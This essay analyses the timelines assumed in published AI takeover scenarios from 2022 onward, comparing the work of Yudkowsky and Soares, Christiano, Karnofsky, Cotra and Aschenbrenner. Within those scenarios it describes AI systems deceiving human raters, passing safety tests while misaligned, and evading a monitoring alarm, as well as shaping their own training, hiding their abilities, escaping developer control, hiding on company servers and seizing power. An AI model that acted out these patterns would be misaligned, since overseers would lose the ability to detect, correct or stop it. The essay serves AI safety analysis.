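# How long from human-level AI to human disempowerment? The intervals assumed in takeover scenarios since 2022

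## What the interval measures

The interval begins with human-level AI, which can do roughly the cognitive work of a skilled human. It ends with disempowerment, when humans can no longer decide their collective future or regain the ability to do so. Some AI researchers argue that the first could lead to the second if AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The interval matters because it is the time people would have to notice a problem and respond. In scenarios published since 2022, it ranges from days to more than a decade.

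Nobody has observed this interval. Each figure is either an assumption an author built into a scenario or an estimate conditional on several earlier developments. Authors also choose different events as the start and end of the interval, so two people who imagine nearly the same future can give figures that are years apart.

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he asked how long AI would take to get from human level to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task). According to Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Bostrom called this transition the takeoff and distinguished three speeds: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). He modelled the rate of improvement as the effort put into making the system smarter divided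 by the difficulty of doing so. Effort should climb steeply once the AI itself supplies most of it, and he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Grace did not think the argument held. One objection raised in the discussion under the guide was that Bostrom had counted on untapped reserves, such as a whole internet for the new AI to read, which developers would probably have used up before reaching human level. The sceptics were right about this, since language models took in much of the internet's text while they were still far below human level.

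In 2021 a pair of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, compared seven takeover scenarios and the assumptions each one requires. In the fast scenarios, an AI gains abilities so quickly that nobody has time to respond, and it must be able to overpower the rest of the world starting from almost nothing. In the slow scenarios, AI systems can take over with weaker abilities because people have already handed them a large part of the economy. But these scenarios need a reason why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, in some cases after visible accidents, and that reason is usually strong competitive pressure. A longer interval therefore requires an explanation of why the extra time did not help, so it is not simply a more cautious version of a short one.

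### Where the clock starts

The earliest starting point in common use is the automation of coding inside an AI company. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, has used two versions of it. The older version, the superhuman coder, appears in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). A company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder. The newer version, the automated coder, comes from the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and only has to replace the company's coding staff. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI would meet this lower standard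 sooner, so an interval counted from the automated coder is longer than one counted from the superhuman coder, even if the rest of the forecast stays the same.

Besides coding, research involves choosing experiments and working out what the results mean. AI that does this as well as the best human researchers is a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, starts takeoff at that milestone. Its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts everything earlier as part of "timelines". On the median dates in *Takeoff Forecast*, starting from the researcher instead of the coder shortens the interval to superintelligence from thirteen months to nine.

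Other authors start the interval only when AI is broadly capable. Top-expert-dominating AI, another of the AI Futures Project's milestones, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's test is whether the system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. A stricter milestone is AI that can do all cognitive work. The group uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) only as a loose label for the whole set of milestones, including automated coding.

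Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) shows how much the starting point matters. Davidson modelled takeoff from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can do 100%. If AGI needs much less computation to train than Davidson's median guess, this period was given about a 40% chance of taking under a year, 70% under three years and 90% under ten. With the larger requirement, takeoff is slower. Davidson's best guess for the next period, from AGI to superintelligence, was less than a year unless humanity chose to go slower. The same scenario could therefore easily last two or three years measured from the 20% point but a few months measured from the 100% point.

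The label "AGI" hides these differences. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey that asked AI academics about two milestones that sound nearly alike. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of all human occupations.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI futures in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, says that the term "AGI" "practically begs to be watered down". In a second essay there, Cotra argues that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it, which inflates their estimates of how long takeoff will last. In an invented example, two forecasters both expect superintelligence in 2032. One uses "AGI" for a system that handles most office tasks under supervision, and expects it in 2027. The other reserves the term for AI that can do every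 cognitive task, and expects that in 2031. The first will report a five-year takeoff and the second a one-year takeoff, although they agree about what will happen. Toner's *The term AGI is almost useless* recommends naming a specific milestone instead, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans for energy and chips.

A very strict definition of "human-level" can make the interval misleadingly short. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* argues that human-level AI is a poor starting point because AI's abilities are so uneven that by the time it matches humans at its weakest intellectual task, it will be far ahead of them at most others. On this view, fully human-level AI arrives at the end of the transition, so an interval measured from that point will be very short.

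### Where the clock stops

Takeoff ends at superintelligence, but a superintelligent system may not have taken control of anything. Intervals that measure the time to loss of control usually end at the point of no return, open takeover or extinction. After the point of no return, humans can no longer regain control, even if nothing visible has happened. Open takeover is the moment when AI acts visibly and decisively against human control. Extinction may come with the takeover, years later or never, since AI systems could leave humans alive but powerless.

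These events can be far apart, so the length of the interval depends on which ones are used. In AI 2027, as its co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), the point of no return comes at the end of 2027, about nine months after the automation of coding. The AI systems kill most humans only in 2030, about three years after the automation.

The point of no return is the end point that matters to anyone who wants to prevent disempowerment. It is also the hardest to date, because it depends on what humans could still have done, which nobody can tell from the events themselves. In some slow scenarios, AI systems take over one decision after another, and there is no single moment when it becomes too late.

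Extinction is easier to pin down because it has a physical precondition, which is that AI systems can keep their power, chips and machines running without people. If they killed every human before reaching this self-sufficiency, they would destroy themselves too. Cotra writes that, with hardware like today's, self-sufficiency would require robots to maintain the power supply and buildings, mine high-purity quartz, make it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Cotra adds that AI systems might firmly control the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Disempowerment could therefore come well before self-sufficiency, so an estimate of when robots could run the whole supply chain gives only an upper bound on when humans might lose control.

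CLR would avoid the question of human level by measuring AI's share of the economy, for example the time it takes to go from 10% of economic activity to 90%. This measure is meaningful whether the AI is one system or millions, but control and output may not move together. Kokotajlo has argued that the point of no return will probably come before economic growth speeds up at all, in which case it would pass before the measured interval began. CLR also raises the question of units, because if the whole world were moving twenty times faster, a short calendar interval would contain a great deal of economic change. CLR allows that political change might lag behind, which would work against people because they respond to AI through politics.

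### Research, building and delay

Three things drive most of the estimates, and a simple sum holds them together:

interval = (research years for humans alone ÷ progress multiplier) + (number of doublings × doubling time) + delay imposed by people − overlap

The first term is research time. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI doing research than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. The multiplier is usually far smaller than the speed-up in any single task. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would write code about a hundred times faster, but they set its progress multiplier at only 5, because experiments would still take time to run and humans would still have to choose them. They guessed that humans alone would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman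 coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Dividing by 5 gives almost ten months, and dividing by 25, their multiplier at the end of the step, gives about two. Their simulation, in which the multiplier rises along the way and the step has a 15% chance of taking no time at all, gave a median of 0.3 years, or nearly four months. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they concede that both the human-only time and the multiplier rest heavily on judgement.

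Building time is the time needed to build whatever must physically exist before the interval ends. An industry grows roughly a thousandfold in ten doublings. The world economy doubles about every twenty years by CLR's figure, and at that pace a thousandfold increase would take two centuries. Forecasters who expect it within a decade assume that robots and factories will build more robots and factories, doubling in a year or less. The number of doublings needed depends on the end point, since self-sufficiency might take many and a takeover through persuasion and delegated authority might take none.

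The third term, the delay that people impose, covers regulation, slow adoption, public resistance and deliberate pauses. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who helped to write AI 2027, estimates one part of this delay, the "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The two views are compatible, because AI companies and chip factories may automate themselves long before law firms and hospitals do. The interval depends on which kind of adoption a takeover requires. If control of the AI supply chain and a few governments is enough, most of the ten years in Alexander's median estimate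 would provide no protection.

Overlap comes off the total because factories can go up while research continues. It disappears if the factories depend on the finished research.

This example of the sum uses invented numbers. Humans alone would need 20 years for the research, and a multiplier of 10 cuts that to 2 years. The AI systems must expand their initial robotic industry 64-fold, which takes six doublings of six months each, or 3 years. Authorities delay construction by 1 year. Building begins halfway through the research, so the two overlap by 1 year. The total is 2 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 5 years.

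Now suppose that in this invented world the clock started at automated coding, that AI reaches top-expert level a year later, that humans pass the point of no return when the research ends, and that extinction follows as soon as the building is done. One sequence of events then yields four different intervals:

| Start of clock | To the point of no return | To extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coding | 2 years | 5 years |
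| Top-expert level | 1 year | 4 years |

Which driver matters more also depends on the end point. If the multiplier rises from 10 to 40 and building still starts halfway through the research, the point of no return comes six months after automated coding instead of two years, while extinction comes after four and a quarter years instead of five. If the multiplier stays at 10 but the doubling time lengthens to a year, extinction comes after eight years and the point of no return still comes after two.

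## Yudkowsky and Soares: the shortest intervals

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their argument implies the shortest intervals in this debate because it makes every term in the sum above small. In their account, AI does years of research very quickly, can do without most ordinary industry, and meets no delay from people because they do not see what is coming. But Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the argument gives no figure for the interval, and the events in the pair's 2025 book would have to take much longer than that earlier statement suggests.

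### The timing claims of 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. The first item cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go and surpassed all human knowledge of the game "after a day or so of self-play". Yudkowsky concluded that AI will not stall at human level for lack of human teachers, and that events will not by default unfold slowly enough for people to react easily. In the second item he argued that a sufficiently capable AI with an ordinary communications link could reach overpowering abilities "independent of human infrastructure". His usual example was nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that make more of themselves from common materials. He wrote that losing to such an AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second.

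The day is how long a program needed to master a game with fixed rules, in which practice requires almost no resources. The single second is the length of the final attack. Neither figure covers the time from human-level AI to an AI that is ready to attack.

Most of the other durations in the list concern rival developers. Yudkowsky supposed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, and he repeatedly imagined a careful company holding back and a careless one destroying the world six months later. These figures measure one developer's lead over another, so they are compatible with a takeoff of a day or of a year. The closest he came to giving a timescale was a remark about an AI that already has a winning plan and sees little to gain from waiting another month.

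Yudkowsky had been more definite in a 2008 essay, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, which defined a fast rise in AI capability as one taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, wrote in 2023 that AI able to do science at a human level would probably far outperform humans "immediately (or very quickly)". When a reader objected that science needs physical experiments, the reply was that forbidding AI to run them would postpone the disaster by "some number of months". In November 2026, Yudkowsky warned in a post of an extinction-level threat "within the unpredictably immediate future" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

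Together, these remarks suggest an interval of hours to months, starting when AI matches human scientists. That range is an inference, because none of the remarks specifies when the interval starts and ends.

### Dating the Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about how a takeover might go. A fictional company, Galvanic, trains an AI called Sable, which remembers what it learns, reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a film version, quotes the passages that give the story's timeline.

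The scenario opens with Galvanic running Sable on a batch of mathematics problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 AI chips. At a hundred thoughts per second on each chip, Sable has more than a trillion thoughts. If each were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think them all. During the run, Sable develops ways of thinking so unlike its old ones that an alarm Galvanic had validated on earlier models fails to go off. The company plans to train Sable further on its answers the next day, and Sable arranges its thoughts so that this training will strengthen the tendencies it is trying to keep.

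From there, the order of events is clearer than how long they take. Sable escapes Galvanic's control, and its copies tamper with the smaller version of the model the company is preparing. Sable builds a specialised AI for biomedicine. A pandemic spreads around the world in several waves and leaves people more dependent on AI. Sable later becomes superintelligent, and humanity goes extinct.

The passages that AI in Context quotes include only two times for these steps, sixteen hours and "tomorrow", so the other durations have to be estimated from what each step involves. Several waves of a pandemic take at least months. The first two waves of COVID-19 in Europe peaked about half a year apart. Sable also has to keep enough people alive and working until it is self-sufficient. The whole story can therefore hardly take less than several months, and a year or more is more plausible.

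This differs from *AGI Ruin* (2022), in which the AI replaces human infrastructure with its own technology and nothing human limits its pace. Sable starts out less capable and must first rely on human infrastructure, so it needs more time and more help. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to argue that even an AGI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would win, because it can copy itself at once, whereas a human takes about twenty years to reach adulthood, and because it can think faster than people and work without breaks.

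Most of the extra time comes after the point of no return, though. If nobody can recall the copies of Sable once they are running outside Galvanic, humans lose control soon after the sixteen-hour run, perhaps within days or weeks. The pandemic and everything after it then fall between losing control and dying. Somebody who thinks governments could still find and shut down those copies would put the point of no return later, when the world can no longer manage without AI, which lengthens the interval before disempowerment from weeks to many months.

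### A large jump in ability

The story depends on Sable becoming dangerous within a single run, before anyone has studied a slightly weaker version of it. Bensinger argued in 2023 that we should expect something like this because human scientific ability is a narrow target. People would have time to adjust only if AI reached that level and stayed there. AI could overshoot it with just one of many possible large advantages, such as speed, a bigger working memory, better arithmetic or the option of running on more hardware. Bensinger points to Go, where AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year.

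Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution. He says humans spent some 40,000 of the last 50,000 years getting to farming, then acquired most of their technology in one late burst, along with behaviour such as contraception that runs against what evolution had selected for. He expects AI's abilities to come in a similar burst and to break many safety measures at about the same time. The analogy suggests slow progress followed by rapid progress, but it doesn't indicate how long either phase would last for AI.

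The most detailed early reply was *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that AI systems will improve AI by doing research and development much as humans do, and that they will get better at it gradually rather than crossing a threshold one day. They will be useful for smaller parts of AI research before they can double its pace, and by the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. Christiano thought the evolutionary analogy was poorly applied, partly because developers can shape what they train, and animal breeding seemed to him a closer comparison.

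The two differed little, however, on how long the transition would take. Christiano expected AI to go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing a large majority of it over a few years. Once AI had a large impact, he thought the world would become unrecognisable in years rather than decades, with a real chance of it taking only months. He also thought AI would go from only doing research to controlling everything, including killer robots, in less than a year, and that the end could well be an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance. Most people outside the field would consider these intervals short.

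As Bensinger understood it, Christiano also expected little time between AI that equals human scientists and superintelligence. He instead expected decades between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and AI that equals human scientists. If so, his prediction has done badly so far. Less than four years after GPT-4, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, though mathematics is only one science.

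Christiano's gradual scenario therefore gives people better information more than it gives them extra time. They would meet many intermediate systems, each a little short of dangerous, and could learn from their failures. Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin* that some failures appear only once an AI is capable enough to win, so lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to the first critical try. Christiano accepted that there is a first critical try but argued that researchers can learn useful things before it. For instance, they can provoke and study deception in weak models.

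The same dispute arose over the book. Clara Collier, one of its reviewers, first accused Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on an explosive takeoff. She later withdrew that wording as too extreme, but maintained that their scenario makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. The scenario supports her reading, because Sable's ability to scale across machines comes from a new training method, and Galvanic does not know what Sable will be able to do. An AI with only human talent could become dangerous through copying and speed without any such surprise, but its developers would then have had earlier models with nearly the same talents to learn from.

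William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who works on the long-term future, wrote a short critical review of the book and put numbers on his own view in the exchange that followed. His best guess is that once AI has fully automated AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates, rather than ten or more, so his multiplier in the sum is 3 to 5. He gives a 10% to 20% chance to much larger explosions, which is far from negligible because those are the cases in which people would have the least time. If humans alone would need ten years (an invented figure) to get from automated AI research to superintelligence, a multiplier of 4 would cut that to two and a half years. Cutting it to three months would take a multiplier of 40. A later section examines the models behind such multipliers.

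MacAskill also argued that developers can test models in a wide variety of situations before trusting them. MIRI's side replied that work on present systems is insufficient, though not irrelevant. Another participant added that nobody can test an AI in the situations that matter most, where it could really take over. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be confident that the work is insufficient, since AI systems near human level could help with it and other safeguards might provide extra time.

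If two and a half years separate automated research from superintelligence, AI systems could do a large amount of safety work and people could check some of it, but in two and a half weeks people could check almost none. Each side's answer about testing depends on the length of the interval, so neither can use that answer to establish how long the interval is.

### Designing technology without long experiments

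A jump in intelligence shortens the interval only if thinking is the slow step. If an AI must grow cells, wait for reactions or test materials, the interval depends on how long the laboratory work takes. Yudkowsky holds that a much smarter mind would need far less evidence than people do. In theory, one bit of evidence, the answer to a perfectly chosen yes-or-no question, can rule out half of the possibilities, so twenty such answers could pick out one hypothesis from about a million. Human scientists use evidence far less efficiently than this theoretical limit allows.

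His favourite precedent is protein folding. Critics used to tell him that even a superintelligence could not work out the shapes of proteins without planet-sized computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted them with high accuracy. The same example came up in the discussion under Bensinger's essay, where fast progress was defended on the grounds that the internet already holds a lot of data from which humans have failed to draw the right conclusions.

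AlphaFold is good evidence that existing data can contain more than people have extracted from it. It is weaker evidence that AI can skip experiments, because laboratories had spent about half a century determining the protein structures it learned from. A participant in that discussion made the related objection that data gathered for one purpose often cannot settle a new question, and that even with a correct design, somebody still has to build the first machine or factory. The defender of the short interval conceded part of this, saying that the need for experiments would make the end come "a little slower in expectation".

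How much slower depends more on the number of rounds of testing than on the speed of thought. If a project takes ten rounds, each with four weeks of thinking followed by two weeks in the laboratory, humans finish in sixty weeks. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster but needs the same ten rounds finishes in about twenty weeks, and thinking even faster would save almost no time. An equally fast AI that needs only two rounds finishes in about four weeks. An interval of days would require designs that work almost at the first attempt, or experiments that take only hours.

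Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how an AI would become such a good designer. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky notes that developers can't train an AI by letting it fail at building nanotechnology a million times. An AI that succeeds must therefore carry over skills from much easier tasks, and he doubts that its good behaviour would carry over with them. Christiano instead expects early AI systems to learn many smaller tasks that give quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that at first involve a lot of humans. Such a project is slower, and many people would see it coming.

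Nobody has tested either account on a technology of the kind Yudkowsky describes. Christiano's account is closer to how developers train AI today, and it fits how physical technologies have developed so far. The low-experiment case requires something no AI has yet done in the physical world, though the AlphaFold result is a reason to be careful about calling it impossible.

### Technology that replaces industry

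Once an AI has a finished design, it still has to build a great many working machines. For this step Yudkowsky relies on technology that copies itself, and his 2022 argument depends on it more than on anything else. Suppose an AI starts with one gram of self-copying machinery and needs a million tonnes, a trillionfold increase that takes about forty doublings. At one doubling an hour, the work takes less than two days. At one every six months, which is closer to what optimists expect of robots and factories, it takes twenty years. These numbers are invented, and a takeover might need far less than a million tonnes, but they show why assuming nanotechnology or self-copying biology shortens the estimate so much: it removes almost all of the time needed for building.

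Christiano objected to the order of events, not to the possibility of such technology. He argued that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, weaker AI systems will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have advanced human research and development so far that the world defending itself will have far better technology than today's. A reader commenting on his post concluded that the AI to worry about is the first one strong enough to attempt a takeover, and that it will not be vastly smarter than it needs to be.

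The Sable story answers much of this objection. Sable makes its move without godlike engineering ability, using a pandemic and human dependence on AI before any superhuman technology. This makes the story more plausible but slower, because Sable must wait until it is self-sufficient and there is no two-day building phase. The point of no return can still come early.

### Hidden ability and the Riemann hypothesis

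People would delay the AI if they knew how capable it had become. In the book, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture unproven since 1859. It solves a few of the other problems but not this one, because a proof would attract too much attention. Three years earlier, Christiano had argued against expecting AIs to hide their abilities like this. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and training selects against any system that holds back. He wrote that before an AI could develop nanotechnology, people would certainly have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

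In reality, a proof found with AI was published. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a certain function. The attempt did raise the minimum share of those zeros that mathematicians can prove to be where Riemann expected. In October an AI proved a weaker statement, which Quanta Magazine covered in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The next day, the people who maintain Lean, the checking software, and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann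 Hypothesis* (2026).

This record fits Christiano's expectation of smaller steps before the large one. It also differs from the story in pace. Sable needs one sixteen-hour run, whereas Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, according to a report cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. But the visible steps still came close together, so people can see every step and have little time to act. Only about three months separate the announcement of the failed attempt from the proof, and Mowshowitz notes that a forecasting site had put the expected date in the 2040s as recently as July and still had it around 2035 just before the announcement.

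The open proof also doesn't rule out hidden ability elsewhere. An AI that had concealed what it could do would have produced no announcement, so the cases that come to light are a biased sample. The episode shows only that one AI reached the ability Sable conceals and, when people directed it to the problem, did the work in the open. Snider (2026) emphasizes this in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, and believes Alpöge would not have noticed anything wrong if Claude had said the problem was beyond it. Snider also considers it lucky that superhuman research has arrived before AI that can act broadly and independently in the world, because this order leaves time to put AI to work on safety.

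Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion. He wrote after the announcement that people had for decades named this theorem as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. If he is right, the time needed for research is about to shrink. The proof is weaker evidence about the rest of his case, since a proof needs no laboratory or factory, and computers can check one within a day. Two weeks have passed without a loss of control, which is too short a time to count against a claim that it would take months.

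Critics have long complained that it is hard to say what would count as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's account. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a reading list for the film about Sable, includes *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Christiano raised the same problem in 2022, writing that Yudkowsky's predictions apply only at some later stage, so there is no track record to assess. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some predictions are easy and others are hard. They argue that one can foresee that a superintelligence would win without knowing how, just as one can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a human without knowing its moves.

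That reply supports the predicted ending but leaves the timing open. Even in chess, someone can be confident about who will win without knowing whether the game will last twenty moves or eighty, and by Yudkowsky and Soares's own division the length of the interval is a hard call. They give reasons why it could be very short, but no probability that it will be.

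## Karnofsky, Cotra and Aschenbrenner: what many copies of a human-level AI could do

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in part that an AGI could win by copying itself, which would require no leap in intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Leopold Aschenbrenner each make an argument based on copying. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it for a day, so a company that has trained a human-level AI can immediately run an enormous number of copies. None of the three says when humans would lose control, but Cotra and Aschenbrenner estimate how fast technology would advance once the copies are at work.

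### From one training run to 300 million copies

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did the arithmetic in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a June 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He supposed that around 2036 somebody trains an AI that can do more or less anything a human could do working remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation), and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Then:

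10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The amount of computation used to train the AI would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs come from an earlier report by Cotra that estimated AI's computing needs by comparison with biology. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the compute used for the same training run would be enough to run only about 32 million copies for a year. He notes, however, that the report's central assumptions taken together would give more than 300 million, because they have human-level AI arriving later and needing more compute to train.

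The answer is a total running time, so the number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training took. Hardware that took a year to train the model could run 300 million copies at once. Hardware that did the same training in three months could run about 1.2 billion.

Karnofsky expected the population to grow from there. The copies could earn money to rent more machines, and they could research how to run more copies on each machine. He compared them to a vast and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Such people would be dangerous without being geniuses, so he thought the AI systems wouldn't need to be superintelligent to be dangerous. He repeated the claim a year later in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023).

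Even if the copies outnumbered people, people could still switch the machines off. Karnofsky replies that the copies would need some property and servers that nobody can shut down, which they might get through human allies or by hiding their activity on a company's own machines. From there they could build up the means to overpower everyone else. This is the least certain part of the argument, and he calls it speculative. He assumes that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate with each other, so the post is only about whether they could win.

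The post gives no interval. Karnofsky says only that the copies could gather resources "quickly". Making the copies would take almost no time, but in the case he considers most likely, companies spread AI through the economy over time, perhaps including robots and weapons, while the AI systems mostly behave well and wait. That sounds like it would take years, though he doesn't say so.

### Cotra's story of Alex

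Karnofsky left the AIs' motive to later posts. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), published a month after Karnofsky's post, describes a motive in a story about a company called Magma and an AI called Alex.

Magma trains Alex in a closed setting on a wide range of computer work. Much of Alex's reward comes from human ratings. It becomes a good planner and comes to understand its own training. The raters sometimes make mistakes, so deceiving them occasionally earns more reward than honesty. Training therefore favours an AI that always looks safe and lies when lying earns more reward, and Alex passes every safety test.

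Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research into chips, robots and AI software. The results pay for more copies and make each copy more capable. Soon Magma's staff cannot follow the details, so they judge Alex by crude signs such as whether profits are rising. Cotra compares them to somebody from 1700 watching a sped-up film of history up to 2022. At some point the copies can expect more reward from seizing control of the reward process than from pleasing people, so they attempt a takeover. Cotra expects the same result if Alex has picked up some other aim in training, because human control would get in the way of most aims.

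The text contains several durations, and they measure different things:

| Duration | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 15 to 30 years from 2022 | When AI that transforms the world could plausibly arrive |
| Late 2020s | When Cotra often imagines the story taking place |
| Months | How long the copies need for decades' worth of innovation |
| A few years | From deployment to technology such as self-copying space probes |
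| 2 to 5 years, rather than 10 or more | From deploying millions of copies to the point where a galaxy-wide civilisation is feasible, if nobody slows things down |
| Months, or no time at all | From undisputed evidence that AI could and would take power to the attempt |

None of these intervals runs from deployment to takeover. Cotra says only that staff lose control "relatively shortly after deployment". If Alex acts before technology has reached its limits, the two to five years are a loose upper limit, and the pace of research suggests the takeover could come within months. The last row of the table gives the warning time, which could be short even if the time from deployment to takeover is long.

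Cotra's figures also depend on the assumption that AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat humanity. This sets the delay imposed by people to zero in the sum. Cotra adopted the assumption to explore what would happen without special precautions, not as a forecast, but adds that competition might make it true. Cotra also assumes that Magma does only basic safety work.

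The takeoff in the story is also faster than Cotra expected. Cotra thought it more likely that many specialised models would improve over years, with no clear division between training and deployment, and that research would already have sped up before anything like Alex existed. Cotra was not convinced that this would be much safer.

One reason is that if Magma catches Alex breaking the rules and penalises it, the training discourages attempts that people can catch, which leaves an AI that waits for a better chance. A failed attempt could warn people and lengthen the interval, yet still leave them less prepared at the end of it.

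### A decade of progress in a year

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the copies do AI research. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and he set out the argument in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the step from AI that can fully do an AI researcher's job to vastly superhuman AI to take about a year, perhaps only a few months and at most a few years.

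Aschenbrenner first estimated how many AI researchers a leading company could run. By 2027, he reasoned, it might have tens of millions of A100-type AI chips, each renting for about $1 an hour. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought 33,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. The chips could therefore match the output of about 170 million people, which he rounded up to 200 million. He reserved half the chips for experiments, which left the equivalent of 100 million researchers working day and night.

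Aschenbrenner then considered running fewer, faster copies. By one estimate he cites, a company can exchange k³ copies of a model for a single copy that runs k² times faster. He started from copies that already work at five times human speed and calculated that the company could instead run a million at a hundred times human speed. This looks about five times too high. If each copy already works five times as fast as a person, a token supply equal to the output of 100 million people supports only 20 million copies. Making those 20 times faster means exchanging about 89 copies for each faster one, which leaves some 220,000. The difference matters little, because he expected the researchers to make the models ten or a hundred times more efficient soon afterwards.

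The last step is to get from the number of researchers to the rate of progress. AI researchers measure progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms improve by about 0.5 OOMs a year, so each year the same result needs about a third as much computation as the year before. Ten years at that rate make 5 OOMs, a factor of 100,000. Making that much progress in one year requires a progress multiplier of 10.

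Aschenbrenner's tenfold multiplier rests on a judgement about how well research effort turns into results, not just on the number of copies. He compared the 100 million copies with the few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory and put the increase in effort at roughly a millionfold, including the copies' greater speed. He judged that this should make progress at least ten times faster. He called that conservative, and it does allow for a great deal of wasted effort.

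### Limited compute and other objections

Aschenbrenner thought the most serious objection was that AI research needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips. A million times more researchers with the same chips would spend most of their time waiting. He accepted that this rules out an overnight explosion, but thought the researchers could get ten times more out of each chip. They could test ideas on small models first, and any efficiency they discovered would let them run more experiments. They would also make fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would cut the computation needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

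Aschenbrenner expected that within about four years a training cluster would be able to run 100,000 GPT-4-level experiments a year. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the largest site to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 2,700 a year, which is 37 times fewer. But Lee counts runs that use as much computation as GPT-4 originally did, while Aschenbrenner allowed for better algorithms. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, algorithmic improvement would close the gap in just over three years, so Aschenbrenner's figure is plausible if the trend holds.

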